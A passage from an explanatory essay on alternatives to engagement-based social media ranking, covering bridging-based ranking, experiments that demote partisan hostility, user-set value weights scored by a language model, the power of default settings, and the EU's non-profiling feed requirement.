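Li and colleagues checked their survey against behaviour and found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also interacted with it more than usual. This is evidence that people don't tap answers at random. But a survey is most useful where answers and behaviour disagree, and an average correlation can't show which is right in those cases.

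### Approval from both sides

A platform can reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call this bridging-based ranking. It aims to increase understanding and trust between groups without making everyone agree. An ordinary feed predicts what a user will like from what similar users liked, so it can put a post at the top even if everyone else hates it. A bridging feed also counts the reactions of people unlike the user.

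One simple rule scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. Suppose a country has a left-wing and a right-wing camp and a small religious minority, and the three groups approve of four posts at these rates:

| Post | Left | Right | Minority | Lower of left and right | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right-wing party | 30% | 2% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
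| Report of harassment of the minority | 20% | 4% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Joke at the minority's expense | 14% | 13% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| News about road repairs | 12% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

An ordinary feed would show a left-wing reader the attack first. A feed that bridges left and right would move the attack to the bottom, as intended, but it would put the joke at the top, because the two large camps can agree at the expense of a third group. Counting the minority as a group fixes that, but the report of harassment, which matters most to the people it concerns, ranks below the post about road repairs either way. A bridging feed depends on someone choosing which divisions count, and it can rank true and important posts low because one side doesn't want to see them.

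The best-known use of the idea is Twitter's Birdwatch, now Community Notes, in which users write notes that correct or add context to posts. The system favours notes that people on both sides of an issue find helpful, and it infers the sides from how people vote. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's researchers found that readers rated these notes more helpful and that the notes were better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study from 2020 similarly found that comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that attracted only one side.

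Both findings come from the companies, and both concern material that responds to a post. A note is meant only to be accurate and useful, and people with different views can often agree on whether it is. A feed also contains jokes, grievances and news from friends, and approval from strangers with opposing views is an odder way to judge those.

Few platforms have tried bridging for a whole feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites Sparkable, a non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed about other things. It also lists the video site Dailymotion, which recommends videos that give a different opinion on topics a user enjoys. Showing people a different opinion differs from finding something both sides approve of, and it could just as well annoy them.

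### Turning down partisan hostility

Researchers can test a new ranking without a platform's cooperation by using a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer before the 2024 US election and reported the results in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The figures here come from that preprint, though *Science* published a later version in 2025.

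A language model checked each political post for eight things that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and unwillingness to mix socially with opponents. A post with at least four counted as hostile. For example, a post would probably qualify if it called the other party's voters untrustworthy scum, rejected any deal with that party, and urged readers not to invite its voters to weddings.

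The study consisted of two experiments, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants in the first experiment spent a week with the hostile posts pushed far down. In the second, some had extra hostile posts from their own side added. Control groups in both kept their normal feeds. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

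| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Both effects on warmth are only just statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, as predicted. Combining them as independent tests of the same idea gives a p-value of about 0.003. The effect on anger didn't last, since participants reported no clear difference in their emotions when surveyed after the experiment. About three-quarters had noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

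Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their experiment was too small to rule one out. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. If that difference is real, it is large enough for a company to notice.

The ranking followed the researchers' list, and nobody asked participants whether they wanted fewer of these posts. Some probably didn't, since hostility towards the other side stayed about the same when Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' own answers. The case for Piccardi's ranking therefore depends mainly on its benefits to society, and someone who thinks the other party is a danger could object that the list treats a justified warning as a problem.

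### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger experiment. They invited other researchers to propose rankings that would benefit society, and a panel of experts judged the entries. Three entries went into the experiment, and the team added two rankings of its own:

- The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
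- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.
- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

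The extension changed the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covered 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept their normal feeds. With all five rankings combined, the results were as follows:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Trust in other people, out of 100 | +1.7 |
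| Index of users' experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Daily time on Facebook | −22 seconds |
| Daily time on Reddit | −12 seconds |
| Daily time on X | +19 seconds |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence | No detectable effect |

The effect on hostility is tiny, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and if the rankings affected none of them, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. But the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, as was the effect in Piccardi's experiment, so there is reasonable evidence that the effect is real.

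The gap between how people felt about their own party and about the other one shrank by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In the longer experiment, the gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Whether that is an improvement depends on how warmly one thinks people should feel about their party.

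The ranking that also demoted insults reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, and Add News reduced it by 0.044. The other three had no statistically significant effect on hostility on their own. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to bridging by approval, reduced the time people spent on X. It relied on a language model's predictions of what each party's supporters would like, not their actual approval, so inaccurate predictions could explain the weak result.

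These feeds also made people's self-reported experience slightly worse. The decline came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced or diluted posts that people might have valued with ones from accounts they didn't follow. Add News was one of the two most successful rankings by the researchers' main standard, but the worst by the users' own. It also didn't increase people's knowledge of the news, which was its original purpose.

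The ranking that demoted insults had no such detectable drawback and may be the better compromise. But its scores came from Google Jigsaw's software, which experts and paid raters had trained to recognise "bridging" language, and Google Jigsaw helped to fund that part of the experiment. Like Piccardi's, this ranking replaced the values implied by engagement with a research team's idea of a good conversation.

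### Letting users set the weights

A feed could use the same technology and let each user decide what to promote. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate posts from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user moves a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the score of post $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\,v_{ik}$$

where $w_k$ is the user's weight for value $k$ and $v_{ik}$ is the model's rating of the post for that value.

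Suppose a user sets caring, responsibility and tolerance to 1, power to −1, and everything else to 0:

| Post | Caring | Responsibility | Tolerance | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity's mission statement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| A woman gives a stranger a kidney | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A change to the train timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A man mocks a beggar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
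| A general boasts of his command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The mission statement ranks first because it touches on several values, though many people would find the kidney donor a better example of what they care about. The mockery gets the same score as the timetable because a post is rated 0 on a value whether it contradicts that value or has nothing to do with it. The system leaves tied posts in the order of the original feed, so if the mockery attracted more engagement, it would still appear above the timetable. Negative ratings for posts that contradict a value would solve this second problem.

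On 4,562 posts, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than an individual human's did (1.07). In a first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one of them re-ranked for a value they held strongly, and had to say which contained more of that value. They chose the re-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They always recognised a feed re-ranked for preserving nature, but did no better than chance with one re-ranked for not upsetting other people.

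In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They found the result harder to recognise when they adjusted several values at once, though this effect levelled off. The re-ranked feeds had an average rank correlation of only 0.06 with the originals.

The sliders work in the sense that people can usually tell what effect they have had, but neither experiment tested whether people would keep using such a feed. The user chooses the weights, but a psychologist chose the list of values and a language model determines which posts express them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an earlier system with a longer list of 78 dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness, which gives users a finer choice, though few people will want to set that many sliders.

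### Who changes the settings?

Staff from most of the platforms at the 2023 workshop said that only a few percent of users use any ranking control apart from the follow button. An internal Meta document, made public in a court case, shows how much the default matters. When a setting that hides the number of likes was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on.

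Neither figure measures how many people want to hide likes. If all of the 35% wanted likes hidden, nearly all of them would fail to ask for it. If only the 0.72% did, nearly all of the 35% were putting up with something they didn't want. An untouched setting is therefore as ambiguous as a click, and most users end up with whatever default the company chose. Better design can help. One platform increased the use of a control tenfold by making it easier to find.

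When people do use controls, their choices can improve the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which the company trained a model on people's clicks on the X that dismisses a post. When the ranking used the model's predictions, people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

When a platform uses controls such as "hide this post" to decide what to show everyone, a small group of active users influences what everyone sees, and some use the controls to harm opponents. If 200 of the 100,000 people who see a post would normally hide it, an organised group of 200 accounts can double the number of hides. Some platforms limit how much such signals count. Randomly timed surveys are harder for a campaign to flood, and they reach people who would never open a settings menu.

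Users can also hand the choice to someone they trust. Bluesky, a rival to X, lets people subscribe to ranking algorithms that other people have made, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help users build their own. Subscribing takes much less effort than setting weights, but subscribers adopt the judgement of whoever made the feed. A language model that takes requests in plain words might make direct control easier. Participants in the workshop liked the idea but doubted that people who won't click on a setting would write whole sentences.

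This problem of effort explains why Twitter could leave cropping to its users, while a platform probably can't leave the selection of posts in a feed to them. Someone posting a photograph makes one decision and sees the result at once. To control a feed, users would have to decide in advance about thousands of posts by other people.

### A feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The law doesn't require this version to be the default or to be chronological. It could, for example, show everyone the most popular posts in their country.

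If people use this option as little as they use other settings, it will change few people's feeds. Twitter's researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. The share can be higher, since 24% of the Americans in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using the chronological feed when the experiment began.

Experiments with chronological feeds give some idea of what people who switch would see. In Meta's 2020 experiments, people with a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This may be partly because the usual feed filtered for quality as well as predicting engagement. The law allows a platform to keep such filters in the version of its feed without profiling,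 as long as they depend on the post and not the reader.

A chronological feed also favours some accounts over others, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. If a reader follows a friend who posts once a day and a news site that posts 40 times, the friend gets one place in 41. The reader may care far more about the friend, but without profiling, the platform can't learn this from the reader's behaviour, so the reader would have to tell it.
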